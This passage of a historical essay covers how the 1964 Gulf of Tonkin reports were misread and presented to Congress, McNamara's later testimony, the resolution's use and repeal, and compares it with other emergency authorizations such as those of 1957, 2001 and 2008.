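On 6 August the NSA issued a summary claiming that North Vietnamese messages "demonstrate irrefutably" a planned attack on the destroyers. Part of its evidence was the sentence "Khoai had met the enemy." Khoai was probably the squadron's commander. The North Vietnamese sent the original message more than two hours after the shooting ended, and translators at San Miguel had rendered it as an instruction for what a torpedo boat must do "when" it met the enemy. An earlier summary had described two propeller planes as enemy bombers shadowing the patrol, but they were probably American planes looking at a North Vietnamese freighter.

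McNamara was dissatisfied too. Late on the afternoon of 6 August, hours after he had described the attack to both houses as fact, a Defense Intelligence Agency officer told the NSA that the secretary found its latest summary "insufficient for his purposes." NSA staff then noticed that they had no intercepts from the period leading up to the attack, and urgently asked the team on the Maddox for proof of it. Within five hours the team replied that it had none. Judging by the times on the messages, the reply came at about 2 a.m. Washington time on 7 August, the day Congress voted. There is no sign that any member of Congress heard about the exchange.

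In October the NSA completed a chronology of the incidents. Hanyok counted 59 reports and translations relevant to 4 August. The chronology used six of them, the only ones that could suggest North Vietnam had meant to attack. For years the NSA relied on this chronology when congressional committees asked what had happened.

Giles calls the chronology an internal history with a small circulation. He stresses that the NSA had sent the original reports to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and others as it produced them, and that it acknowledged in its summary of 5 August that the three boats in the alert had probably not taken part. Hanyok replies that the chronology came out of a joint review for the directors of the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Giles is right that the contrary reports were not withheld, but busy officials rely on summaries because they cannot read dozens of separate reports,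 and these summaries presented only one side. Lieutenant Colonel Delmar Lang, who compiled the chronology, later admitted that he and his colleagues "had some reservations at the time."

The Vietnamese text behind the message about losses is missing from the NSA's files, and so is a San Miguel translation that probably contained it. Giles suggests that the NSA destroyed them routinely, as it did much raw material. Hanyok answers that these were finished reports, which the agency normally kept, and that they are the only ones missing.

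He is cautious about motive. He calls the selection of evidence deliberate, "an active effort to make SIGINT [signals intelligence] fit the claim," but he found no document that explains it. The people involved firmly denied that the administration had pressured them, and he accepts this. He thinks they believed the Navy had been attacked and explained away whatever did not fit.

The New York Times gave a harsher version in 2005, which History News Network's *Robert J. Hanyok* reprints. Two people familiar with the study told the Times that NSA officers had distorted the intelligence to cover up their mistakes. The released study does not support this claim, though it would help to explain the missing papers. The NSA was still withholding the study when the Times reported on it. According to the National Security Archive, the historian Matthew Aid had alerted the Times after learning that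 senior officials were trying to block its release.

### Those who believed in the attack

The Pentagon Papers, finished in 1969, treat the second attack as real. So does the Navy's own 1986 history, by Edward Marolda and Oscar Fitzgerald, which calls the evidence conclusive. Neither conclusion still stands, because both relied on the NSA's 1964 intelligence case. Hanyok found that the Navy's historians had linked parts of two unrelated intercepts. The Pentagon Papers appeared decades before anyone outside government could compare the translation with San Miguel's originals. The NSA made that possible in 2005 and 2006, when it released nearly 200 documents, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008).

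The sailors' testimony is the best remaining evidence. Four men on the Turner Joy thought they saw a white streak in the water, and others reported a searchlight. In Proceedings (2010), the Naval Institute's magazine, an officer who sat in on the Pentagon's inquiry a few days later recalls an investigator asking a petty officer whether he might have mistaken a dolphin's trail for a torpedo's wake. The petty officer answered, with some anger, that he had served in destroyers for 15 years.

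There is no reason to doubt that such witnesses were sincere, but they were looking at a rough sea in the dark, amid gunfire and flares, after officers had told them to expect torpedo boats. If their sightings were right, the pilots overhead and every listening station in the region must have missed the boats.

McNamara took decades to change his mind about the second attack. In his 1995 memoir, *In Retrospect*, he still found the evidence for it convincing. That November he went to Hanoi and asked General Vo Nguyen Giap, North Vietnam's defense minister in 1964, what had happened on 4 August, and Giap told him that nothing had. McNamara softened his position somewhat in the introduction to the paperback edition, and in the documentary *The Fog of War* (2003) he said plainly that the attack had not happened.

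### Error, distortion and fabrication

People who call the second incident a lie may mean that it did not happen, that officials knew it had not happened, or that officials staged it. The evidence for the first claim is very strong. It comes from several independent sources, and the main evidence for an attack has turned out to be a mistranslation.

It is harder to say whether officials knew there had been no attack, and the answer depends on the day. On 4 August McNamara and Sharp seem to have believed that there had been some kind of attack, since they spent the afternoon asking each other and the ships for proof. Prados (2004) is more critical in *The Gulf of Tonkin Incident, 40 Years Later*, arguing that top aides knew the signals were mistaken and welcomed the justification for a vote.

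Some officials doubted that the second attack had happened. The head of the NSA group responsible for the reports seems to have been skeptical by the morning of 5 August. Ray Cline, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, later recalled that "we knew it was bum dope" coming from the fleet, but that they had instructions to pass on the facts without discussing the quality of the evidence. Some of these memories date from after the war had become a disaster, when it was flattering to have been a skeptic. Johnson's doubts are better attested. Within days he remarked, to George Ball according to the military historian Edward Drea, that "those damn, stupid sailors were just shooting at flying fish." The Vietnam War Commemoration notes that in public he spoke of a confirmed attack.

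The evidence supports only the charge that officials told Congress they were certain of the second attack when they were not. This is less serious than inventing an attack, but Johnson signed the resolution without correcting the record.

Little evidence supports the third claim, that the attack was staged. The United States did provoke North Vietnam. American listening stations had been told that the patrols were meant to "stimulate and record" North Vietnamese reactions. On the night of 4 August, another 34A raid was heading up the coast to shell the island of Hon Matt, which McNamara did not mention even in his 1968 testimony. But these provocations don't show that anyone invented an attack. The Joint Chiefs approved an urgent recall of the raiders that night. The patrol's own commander was questioning the attack within an hour of the last shot, when anyone staging it would have wanted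 him to confirm it.

In a similar incident six weeks later, on 18 September, two other destroyers on a DESOTO patrol, the Morton and the Edwards, fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. This time the NSA corrected a listening station that had reported plans for an attack on the patrol, pointing out that the intercepted message might equally refer to South Vietnamese raiders. The Joint Chiefs prepared another reprisal but ordered a search for wreckage, as Herrick had proposed in August. The searchers found nothing, not even an oil slick, and Johnson ordered no strike.

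## Later testimony and the fate of the authority

The May draft stayed secret for more than three years after the vote. By 21 December 1967 William Bundy had told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that officials had prepared a draft some months before the incidents, and newspapers soon reported it. Fulbright had turned against the war by then, and his staff were already reviewing ship logs and cables from August 1964.

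On 20 February 1968, days before McNamara left office, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned him in a closed hearing. Fulbright asked whether he had seen the draft. According to the committee's published transcript, McNamara replied that he had read in a newspaper a few weeks earlier that there had been one. He said he didn't believe he had ever seen it, though his memory was not clear, and that Bundy did not remember him seeing it. McNamara thought it was apparently a working paper that "hadn't advanced to a point of decision within the Government."

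It is hard to believe that McNamara first learned of the draft from a newspaper. In June 1964 he had argued for a resolution at a restricted session in Honolulu where William Sullivan read a draft text aloud. Two weeks later McGeorge Bundy sent him an index of likely questions about the resolution. McNamara may never have had a copy of the draft, and he could have forgotten the reading. But his answer left the senators with the impression that the draft was a minor State Department paper.

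The draft's text became public in June 1971, after Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon official who had worked on the Pentagon Papers, gave the study to the press. The New York Times reported that the target list accompanying the draft had allowed Johnson to order the August reprisal on less than six hours' notice. The draft now looked like part of a plan for war, but Congress had repealed the resolution five months earlier.

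### A contingency plan or a pretext?

Officials said in 1967 that the draft was ordinary contingency planning, and documents from 1964 describe the planning in similar terms. In March 1964 Michael Forrestal wrote in a covering note, published as the State Department's *Political Scenario in Support of Pressures on the North*, that the civilian planners wanted to keep direct American action "as a contingency." *Military Pressures Against NVN* reports that Johnson's advisers that spring linked the use of force to a major reversal, chiefly in Laos, and hoped to avoid it.

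The officials' actions in August also fit this account. William Bundy was on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, when Rusk phoned him on the morning of 4 August. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Gulf of Tonkin, The 1964 Incidents Part II* (1968) reports that the Joint Chiefs later searched their records for air units that had been on alert before the incidents to move to South Vietnam or Thailand, and found none.

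Johnson's restraint over the following months is even better evidence that he was not looking for an excuse to bomb the North. Just before the November election, the Viet Cong attacked American bombers at the Bien Hoa airfield. In late December they bombed an American officers' quarters in Saigon. Maxwell Taylor, by then the ambassador there, recommended retaliation both times, and Johnson refused. In *Dean Rusk interviewed by Richard Rusk, Thomas Schoenbaum, and William Bundy* (1985), Rusk conceded that the election might have had something to do with the first refusal. It cannot explain the second, which came after the vote.

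Critics believed the administration had been waiting for an occasion to seek the resolution. Morse spoke to McNamara in 1968 of the administration "having in their pocket a resolution ready to spring on us." The Joint Chiefs had certainly wanted more than a contingency plan. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2a* explains that they treated the spring planning as preparation for near-term action, while the civilians working on the same scenarios did not. McGeorge Bundy's June memorandum, which mentions an emergency session, supports the critics best because he wrote it before the incidents. He expected a crisis to make the vote easy but did not propose to cause one.

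Others did propose deliberate provocation, but only after Congress had voted. A September plan, *Draft of Plan of Action for South Vietnam*, reprinted by Teaching American History, called for actions that would make Hanoi increasingly apprehensive. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, wanted North Vietnam's response to provide "good grounds for us to escalate if we wished." On 7 September Johnson's senior advisers decided against deliberate provocation while the Saigon government was so weak, but thought they might recommend it by early October. That autumn Johnson also ordered preparations for a response in case anything happened to another DESOTO patrol. According to McGeorge Bundy's *Memorandum for the Record*, he wanted one that would make the enemy "swallow his teeth."

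George Ball, the former under secretary of state, went further in a 1977 BBC interview. He recalled that many officials had been looking for an excuse to start bombing, and that some thought trouble for a destroyer would provide it. Ball was well placed to know, but he had opposed the escalation from inside the government and was speaking after the war was lost. The surviving papers from before August 1964 do not show anyone planning to use a patrol to create such an excuse.

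The defenders' memories need as much caution. In another interview Rusk said that Johnson "was not looking for a pretext to enlarge the war." He recalled that about thirty congressional leaders met Johnson on 4 August and urged him to ask for a resolution, and he called this the origin of section 2. But only 16 leaders came, McNamara had included a resolution in his plan before they arrived, and the core of section 2 had been drafted ten weeks earlier. Rusk was probably sincere, since he also still believed that the second attack had happened, but his account leaves out the preparation that the critics were asking about.

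William Bundy's recollection is better supported. In the 1985 interview he said that officials had drafted a resolution in June 1964 and Johnson had rejected it, apparently because they had no clear plan of action and would only have excited everybody. The June papers confirm the drafting but do not record Johnson's reasons.

In December 1967 the Foreign Relations Committee received an anonymous letter, apparently from someone who worked in the government. The writer called the incident "a confused bungle" rather than "a put-up job," and said Johnson had used it to justify a course the military had already urged on him. Morse read the letter aloud and warned his colleagues to treat it with caution. McNamara denied some of its details, including a claim that the Pentagon had taped his calls with the president.

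The papers of 1964 support most of the letter's judgment, though civilians had wanted the resolution as much as the military had. The May draft shows that officials wanted broad authority and had largely settled its terms before they had an incident to justify it, but it cannot show that they meant to create an incident.

### McNamara's two accounts

In his 1968 opening statement, McNamara said that the essential facts looked the same as they had in 1964, but his account of the raids had changed. On 6 August 1964 he had told the senators that the Navy had no role in South Vietnamese actions and did not even know of any. That statement was removed from the transcript before publication. In 1968 he said that senior commanders had known about the raids and that by "our Navy" he had meant the destroyers. He now claimed only that those aboard had not known the details.

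Albert Gore of Tennessee, a Democrat, pointed out that this was a much narrower claim. McNamara had trouble defending even that. He first said, "The Maddox did know what 34A was, no question about that." Later in the day, he said he did not believe the patrol's commander, Captain Herrick, had known what the term stood for. Fulbright produced a cable to the ship listing the possible benefits of its patrol, including drawing North Vietnamese boats away from the raids.

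Fulbright also read out a message that Herrick had sent some 15 hours before the second incident, warning that North Vietnam considered the patrol "directly involved" with the raids. McNamara called this "sheer speculation, and an unfounded speculation." He said that Herrick could no longer recall any basis for it and that a captured North Vietnamese officer had distinguished between the two operations. But McNamara himself had told Johnson on 3 August 1964 that the raids undoubtedly had a bearing on the first attack. The senators did not know about that call, so they could not question him about it.

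McNamara had discussed South Vietnamese operations informally with senators on 3 August and had told them that the United States supplied the boats. An official interviewed in WGBH's *L.B.J. takes charge* also recalled that congressional leaders knew about the 34A raids, and denied any deception. These accounts answer the charge that the administration completely hid the raids, but they do not make the statement about the Navy true.

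McNamara's testimony about the law of the sea was better supported. He said the destroyers had stayed in international waters, because North Vietnam claimed no more than three miles until September 1964. Naval intelligence had made the same assumption in a May 1963 message, but warned of a "good possibility" that Hanoi would claim 12 miles if the issue came up. The Maddox was ordered to stay 15 miles from China but was allowed to go within eight miles of North Vietnam's coast and four miles of its islands. The patrol was therefore probably lawful, though the Navy had reason to expect that Hanoi would object.

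In 1968 McNamara relied heavily on intercepted messages, which Fulbright did not think anyone had mentioned to the committee on 6 August 1964. McNamara's new statement cited a "highly classified and unimpeachable" source, which had reported during the engagement that the attack was under way. He asked the staff to leave because none of them had the necessary clearance, then showed the senators four messages. Gore said that none of them supported the statement. McNamara pointed to one in which North Vietnamese boats reported an enemy plane falling and a vessel damaged, and said that he and Gore differed "on the meaning of words." The NSA had misread the key messages, but no senator could have known this at the time.

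Stuart Symington of Missouri asked McNamara whether he would have reached the same conclusion without the intercepts, and McNamara said yes. In 1964, however, he had told the National Security Council that only the secret intelligence settled the matter. The change was convenient because it made the decision seem less dependent on evidence that the committee's staff could not examine.

Fulbright said that he would not have rushed the resolution through if he had seen Herrick's message recommending a complete evaluation. He said of his role, "I regret it more than anything I have ever done in my life." McNamara answered that Herrick had questioned details of the attack, not whether it happened, and that officials had resolved those questions before the strike. But Ellsberg, who read the cables at the Pentagon that day, writes in *Excerpt from Ellsberg's Memoir, Secrets* that the message was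 "enough to put everything earlier in question," though he was a famous opponent of the war by the time he wrote the memoir.

The committee had trouble getting beyond official accounts. Fulbright said that a Navy commander had come to the staff to relieve his conscience, and that the Navy had sent him for a psychiatric examination the next day. The doctors found him fit for duty. McNamara called such retaliation unbelievable and promised an investigation. The Defense Department also refused to release a study of how commanders had handled the incident, saying its author had lacked essential sources.

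Even so, the senators treated McNamara gently. The New York Review of Books described their mood as "nostalgic," and Morse praised him as one of the most dedicated public servants he had known. The committee released the transcript within days but never published a final report, according to the State Department.

### What the authority was used for

Johnson made little use of the resolution for six months. On 7 February 1965 the Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku, in South Vietnam's central highlands, and Johnson sent 49 Navy aircraft to strike the area around Dong Hoi, in North Vietnam. Systematic bombing began in March. Marines landed that month to guard an air base, and by early June American troops were patrolling aggressively beyond their defenses. In July Johnson decided to send large combat forces.

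Johnson did not ask Congress for new authority for any of this. In May 1965 he requested $700 million for the war and told members that a vote for the money was also a vote to persist. The House approved the request 408 to 7 and the Senate 88 to 3. Rusk maintained in 1985 that the policy of helping South Vietnam had never changed. William Bundy admitted that the administration had "perhaps a little bit fudged" the troops' new mission, and believed Johnson had been anxious to protect his domestic legislation.

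History.com's *Tonkin Gulf Resolution challenged* recounts that by August 1967 Fulbright was arguing that Johnson had no mandate for a war on this scale. That month Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state and a former attorney general, defended the president before the Foreign Relations Committee. He said that declarations of war had become outmoded for limited conflicts, and that the resolution, together with the Southeast Asia treaty, had given Congress a say and was the "functional equivalent" of a declaration.

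Morse dismissed Katzenbach's argument as "pure nonsense legally," but the text supported it. Section 2 covered the use of armed force without any limit on scale, and Fulbright had told the Senate in 1964 that it could lead to war. The weakness in the argument was that the administration had obtained the vote by assuring members that it did not want a wider war and by describing a doubtful attack as certain. Clifford Case, a New Jersey Republican, said in 1968 that his basic concern was the later use of the resolution "in ways that were never intended by Congress."

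The day after Katzenbach testified, Johnson told reporters that he had not needed the resolution for his past or current actions. He added that Congress could withdraw it if members thought he had acted wrongly. He could therefore claim the support of Congress while denying that he depended on it. Anyone who wanted to end the war by repealing the resolution had to overcome both arguments.

### An exit that nobody used

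Congress could have ended the authority at any time by concurrent resolution, without the president's signature. Morse tried to repeal it in March 1966 by amending a bill to fund the war, but the Senate voted 92 to 5 to set his amendment aside. Many senators who doubted the war would not withdraw support from a president with more than 200,000 troops in the field. Repeal would also have meant disowning their own votes. In *New Resolution Needed*, a speech preserved in the CIA's files, a senator who had tried to rescind the resolution said repeal had almost no chance and proposed a new statement of policy on the war instead.

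The exit clause had removed the danger of a veto, but the main obstacle to repeal had always been winning a majority in each house. Each month of fighting made it politically riskier to vote for repeal. If the resolution had expired on a fixed date, Johnson would have had to win a majority to renew it.

Repeal became possible under Richard Nixon, who took office in 1969 and did not defend the resolution. He relied instead on his power as commander in chief to protect American troops while he withdrew them. In 1970 his administration said it did not depend on the resolution and would not oppose repeal. After American forces entered Cambodia that spring, Robert Dole of Kansas, a Republican who supported Nixon's policy, proposed repeal as an amendment to a bill on foreign military sales. The Senate adopted the amendment in June by 81 to 10.

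In July the Senate also passed a concurrent resolution, the method the 1964 law had provided for ending the authority without the president's consent, but the House did not act on it. Dole's amendment passed as part of the sales bill, and Nixon, who no longer claimed to need the authority, signed the bill on 12 January 1971.

The war continued after the repeal. In February 1971, less than a month later, American aircraft supported a South Vietnamese invasion of Laos, and in 1972 Nixon resumed heavy bombing of North Vietnam. Ernest DaCosta, a soldier, argued in court that the repeal had made his orders to Vietnam unlawful. A federal appeals court rejected his claim in 1971 because Congress was still paying for the war and had extended the draft while Nixon brought troops home.

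Members of Congress kept looking for another way to end the war. At a later hearing, broadcast as *Fulbright Hearings On Legislation To End The Vietnam War* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), Fulbright complained that he had never understood how the administration expected the war to end. Congress finally cut off funds for American combat in Indochina from 15 August 1973. By then the troops had left Vietnam and only the bombing of Cambodia remained.

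### The War Powers Resolution

In November 1973 Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto. It requires a president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities and to report within 48 hours of doing so. He must withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 if their safety requires it, unless Congress has declared war or specifically authorized the action.

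These rules corrected several faults of the 1964 law. A president now needs a majority in Congress to continue a war, whereas under the 1964 law his opponents needed one to stop it. An appropriation or a treaty no longer counts as permission to fight unless a statute expressly says so, which rules out Johnson's argument from the $700 million vote. The president must also report at least every six months while the fighting lasts, a duty Congress imposed in the 1957 Middle East resolution but left out in 1964.

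The law has been enforced much less strictly than its text requires. Presidents have disputed its constitutionality and interpreted "hostilities" narrowly. The law also lets Congress order a withdrawal by concurrent resolution, but in 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot change legal rights and duties without presenting a measure to the president. Most lawyers think the ruling made this provision unenforceable. It would have cast the same doubt on the 1964 resolution's exit clause.

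The War Powers Resolution also does little to prevent Congress from acting on a mistaken account of an incident. The 48-hour report comes from the executive branch, and Congress does not have to wait for anyone else to check the evidence before it votes. The law also does not require an authorization to have an expiry date or a geographical limit. Under this law, Johnson would have had to report on the reprisal by the evening of 6 August, and he could have described the second attack as McNamara did that morning. Congress could still have passed the same resolution the next day by adding one sentence to say that it was a specific authorization under the act.

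## Other emergency laws, with and without a ready text

In 1964 officials had a draft resolution before anyone reported an attack on a ship, so the Tonkin case alone cannot show whether the draft or the attack did more to produce the law. Other emergency laws allow a rough comparison, because in some cases the president had a text but no attack to cite, and in others the drafting began only after an attack.

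A request from the president is normal whether or not a text is ready beforehand. Ackerman and Grimmett (2003), in *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force*, count eleven formal declarations of war by the United States, in five wars, and each followed a presidential request. A White House draft is therefore not suspicious in itself, and its age and what Congress does to it matter more.

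### 1957 and 2002: a text without an attack

On 5 January 1957 President Eisenhower asked Congress to approve in advance the use of force in the Middle East. The Suez crisis of the previous autumn had weakened Britain and France there, and he wanted to keep the Soviet Union from taking their place. But nobody had attacked American forces, and no deadline required a vote that week.

Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had drafted the resolution. According to Time's *The Word for the Middle East*, it "authorized" the president to use the armed forces as he thought necessary to defend countries that asked for help against communist armed aggression. It also included up to $200 million in aid. Voteview's *85th Congress > House > Vote 2* records that the House agreed by 262 to 146 to consider the text under a closed rule, which limits floor amendments. The House passed the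 resolution the next day, 30 January, by 355 to 61, with only trivial changes.

The Senate took much longer. In mid-February its Foreign Relations and Armed Services Committees voted 20 to 8 for a new version, which declared that the United States was "prepared" to use force if the president found it necessary but no longer authorized him to use it. Mike Mansfield of Montana, one of the Democrats behind the change, said, "We reaffirmed and reasserted the President's authority as Commander in Chief." Eisenhower had wanted Congress to grant him the power and share responsibility for using it, but the new wording left him with whatever power he already had.

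On the floor, senators voted 58 to 28 to keep the $200 million. They also voted 48 to 43 to add Mansfield's provision letting the president help the United Nations force between Egypt and Israel, according to JTA's *Senate Votes U.S. Aid to U.N. Force on Israel-Egyptian Frontiers*. Congress took 61 days to pass the resolution. The Senate approved it on 5 March by 72 to 19, and The Harvard Crimson reported that the House accepted the Senate's version two days later by 350 to 60.

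This scrutiny did little to narrow the president's discretion. The Harvard Crimson reported in February that Eisenhower and Dulles were inclined to think the committees' language was meant to give him the authority he had asked for. The May draft borrowed its formula on force from this law, so the wording came from senators who had rewritten a president's text without hurry.

Iraq had also made no new attack when President George W. Bush asked for authority to use force against it. The White House sent a draft to the leaders of both parties on 19 September 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Congress passed the resolution on 11 October, 22 days later and less than four weeks before an election. It left out a clause that would have let the president use force to restore peace and security throughout the region.

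### 1955 and 2001: an attack, then a text

In January 1955 Chinese communist forces attacked small islands near the mainland that the Nationalist government on Formosa still held. On 20 January Dulles sent Eisenhower a draft message to Congress. In a covering note printed with the State Department's *Draft Message From the President to the Congress* (1955), he apologized that he had written it "in the face of considerable interruptions." Eisenhower sent a message four days later, and the committee chairmen introduced the resolution, as their successors would in 1964. The House passed it on 25 January by 410 to 3, according to EBSCO, and the Senate on 28 January by 85 to 3.

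Congress made no significant changes. The Senate voted 83 to 3 against an amendment to keep American forces off the Chinese mainland. The Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, complained to reporters that Eisenhower was asking for authority he already had, according to Time's *Debate on Formosa*.

Dulles may have had an older text in mind. On 2 April 1954, while communist forces were besieging the French at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, he had taken a draft resolution on Southeast Asia to the White House. Eisenhower never sent it to Congress. The text, which the State Department has published, would have expired on 30 June 1955, or earlier if Congress passed a concurrent resolution. In January 1955 Dulles told Eisenhower that he was unsure about "the June 30, 1956 date" in his new draft, which looks like the same kind of limit set a year later. The 1954 text also stated that it did not reduce Congress's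 authority to declare war. The May 1964 draft had neither an end date nor such a statement, but the 1954 text shows that officials drafting in secret sometimes include limits.

The attacks of 11 September 2001, in which hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, are a clearer case because nobody doubted that they had happened. The White House gave congressional leaders a draft the next day. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007) prints that draft beside the law that Congress passed on 14 September, by 98 to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House.

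After its recitals, the White House draft is a single sentence. It would have authorized force against those responsible for the attacks and those who had helped or harbored them. It would also have let the president use force to "deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression," which could have covered any country, group or person, with no time limit. Key legislators objected, and the final text allows force to prevent future terrorism only against those linked to the September attacks. Congress also added a section stating that the law was a specific authorization under the War Powers Resolution and did not replace any of that act's requirements.

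Congress made a concession in the preamble by adding a recital that the president has constitutional authority to "deter and prevent" international terrorism. The Supreme Court held in 1889 that a preamble cannot confer powers, but Bush cited the recital when he signed the law. His lawyers later relied on the law itself to justify electronic surveillance without approval from the court that normally authorizes it. Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader in 2001, wrote in 2005 that the White House had asked minutes before the vote to add the words "in the United States and" to the clause on force, and that he had refused. The official record of the debate does not mention this request.

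The process in 2001 was no more thorough than in 1964. Congressional leaders negotiated the wording with the White House themselves, and no committee reported on it. The Senate then agreed to hold no more votes until the middle of the following week, so any House amendment would have delayed the resolution by several days. The House rejected a proposal to require a report from the president every 60 days. Fulbright had also cited delay in opposing Nelson's amendment in 1964, but in 2001 the leaders had removed the most far-reaching clause before the Senate suspended votes.

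There is no known earlier draft of the 2001 authorization. The Congressional Research Service traces the idea to Bush's talks with congressional leaders after the attacks, and the earliest text it identifies is the White House draft of 12 September. But it relied on newspapers, public statements and the debates, and such sources would have missed the May 1964 draft for more than three years. All four recitals in the White House text refer to the attacks, but this is weak evidence that the whole text was new, because in 1964 officials also put new recitals about ships above older material. The clause on terrorism and aggression in general could most easily have been written before the attacks, though there is no evidence that it was.

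A congressional newsletter printed the White House text on 14 September, and on 1 October Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who had voted for the Tonkin resolution, read it into the Senate record. Anyone could see within three weeks what the president had asked for and what Congress had refused, while the May draft took seven years to reach the public.

### The Treasury's "Break the Glass" memorandum

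The bank rescue of 2008 resembles the Tonkin case more closely in its preparation. Early that year Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had his staff work on options for a financial collapse. Phillip Swagel, the assistant secretary for economic policy, wrote the main memorandum with Neel Kashkari. Swagel's *The Financial Crisis* (2009) describes the Treasury's decisions and the constraints on the people making them.

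The memorandum, "Break the Glass," went through more than a dozen versions in March and April, in discussions with the Federal Reserve, the central bank. In April Paulson took both men to see its chairman, Ben Bernanke, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*. The memorandum set out four options: the government could buy banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages into loans it guaranteed. It envisaged a fund of $500 billion. One estimate put American financial institutions' likely losses on mortgage securities at half that.

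All four options needed an act of Congress, and the Treasury did not ask for one. Swagel recalls that it was "unimaginable" for Congress to give the secretary such a fund while the economy was still growing. Paulson and Bernanke would have had to announce that the financial system was close to collapse, and by then it might have been too late. *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018), also by former Treasury officials, adds that a failed request might have caused the collapse they feared. Johnson's advisers had faced a similar difficulty in June 1964, when asking Congress for authority could have made matters worse whether or not it agreed.

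The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and investors began pulling money out of funds they had thought safe. On 18 September Paulson and Bernanke told congressional leaders that the economy was in severe danger. Two days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. This was the first of the April options, with the amount increased. The secretary would set the terms, and no court or agency could review his decisions.

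Congress did not accept the three-page draft. By 22 September Senator Christopher Dodd, who chaired the banking committee, had a 21-section counter-draft that included provisions on executive pay, foreclosures and a special inspector general. The Treasury and the leaders of both parties agreed on a longer bill, but the House rejected it on 29 September by 228 to 205. The S&P 500 fell almost 9 percent that day. The Senate passed an amended version, which also raised the limit on deposit insurance and extended some tax breaks, and the House approved it on 3 October by 263 to 171.

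The final law released the money in stages and created an inspector general and a congressional oversight panel for the program. It set fairly modest limits on executives' pay and required the government to get warrants, or rights to buy shares, in firms that sold it assets. Swagel later said that making the original proposal so short was a communication mistake, since the Treasury had meant it only as a starting point.

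The law was broader than the Treasury's first proposal in one respect. It let the secretary buy not only mortgages but any other financial instrument if he decided, after consulting Bernanke, that this was necessary for financial stability. Jester and colleagues had doubted that buying mortgage assets would work and wanted broad authority. Before the final vote, they and Bernanke told Paulson that the government would probably have to put capital directly into banks, and Paulson told Bush the same. In public, however, Paulson and Bernanke had argued for buying assets. On 14 October the Treasury announced that it would spend $250 billion on bank shares, the third of the April options. It later used the program for the car industry too.

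The preparation therefore seems to have helped the Treasury more after the vote than before it. Officials had already considered buying stakes in banks, wanted a law broad enough to allow it, and presented a program to the banks ten days after Congress acted. Waiting for a crisis also had a drawback. Swagel thinks the Treasury's public warnings of disaster, made to win support for the law, must have contributed to the collapse in spending that autumn. Officials who know that a proposal can pass only in an emergency have a strong incentive to describe the emergency in the most alarming terms.

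### Speed and scope

The table counts days from the president's request, or from the date a draft reached congressional leaders, to the final vote.

| Measure | Text before the event | Event | Request or draft | Final vote | Days | Changes by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formosa, 1955 | None known, though Dulles had a 1954 draft on Southeast Asia | Attacks on Nationalist islands | 24 January | 28 January | 4 | None of substance |
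| Middle East, 1957 | Text written for the request | No single attack | 5 January | 7 March | 61 | "Authorized" became "prepared"; help for the UN force added |
| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | May draft, ten weeks old | Two reported attacks, one of them doubtful | 5 August | 7 August | 2 | None |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | None known | Attacks on New York and Washington | 12 September | 14 September | 2 | Force against terrorism and aggression in general removed; War Powers section added |
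| Iraq, 2002 | Text written for the request | No new attack | 19 September | 11 October | 22 | Force to restore peace in the wider region removed |
| Bank rescue, 2008 | April memorandum of options, but no bill | Lehman's failure and a run on funds | 20 September | 3 October | 13 | Staged funding, oversight and pay limits added; range of assets widened |

These cases give little reason to think a ready text makes Congress act faster. The Tonkin resolution and the 2001 authorization both took two days, although officials had apparently begun drafting only the Tonkin resolution before the event. A resolution on the use of force is short, and White House lawyers can write one overnight. Congress acted within four days whenever it believed an enemy had just attacked, but took at least three weeks on the two war measures that did not follow a new attack.

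The bank rescue is an exception, because the crisis was acute and the Treasury had prepared for months, yet the House voted the bill down. Most voters had not yet felt the crisis, and the remedy gave public money to banks. Members could also vote against the bill without seeming to abandon troops under fire.

A ready text may have more effect on the scope of a law, but the evidence is mixed. In 1964 officials responded to an incident at sea by seeking the power to fight for other countries, which they had wanted since May. In 2008 Treasury staff sought a law that would allow more than the purchases the department had publicly proposed. In both cases, earlier planning had given officials an aim that went beyond the immediate event. But in 2001 the White House asked for authority to use force against terrorism and aggression everywhere, apparently without any earlier draft.

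How much authority the president gets depends heavily on whether congressional leaders are willing to negotiate. In 2001 they cut the broadest clause despite having only two days. In 1957 the Senate had two months and produced wording that suited the White House. Unlike the 1964 Congress, members in 2001 could also draw on the experience of Vietnam and the War Powers Resolution.

Six cases cannot separate these influences. They involve different presidents, party majorities and subjects, and five of the six concern military force. Custody hardly varies, because the executive wrote the first text each time and no committee had studied it beforehand. The set also leaves out drafts that officials never sent, like Dulles's in 1954, and any that are still secret. The argument that a ready text does not affect speed is fairly good, because 2001 closely matches 1964. The argument that it affects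 scope rests mainly on what officials in 1964 and 2008 had already wanted, and they might have asked for the same powers without a draft.

### Orders that need no vote

A ready text should save more time when the executive can use it without asking Congress. The legal department of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept the *Doomsday Book* (2006), a collection of emergency documents and memoranda for its own use. The bank could use such documents under powers it already had. It has since released 122 pages, with some passages removed, and withheld other documents.

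Presidents have a more far-reaching collection of drafts, called Presidential Emergency Action Documents. These are executive orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that officials prepare for particular emergencies so that the president can sign them at once. Eisenhower's administration wrote the first ones in case of a Soviet nuclear attack, and later administrations extended them to other emergencies. There were 56 in 2017. They are classified, and according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns for more oversight of them, no complete document has leaked or been declassified.

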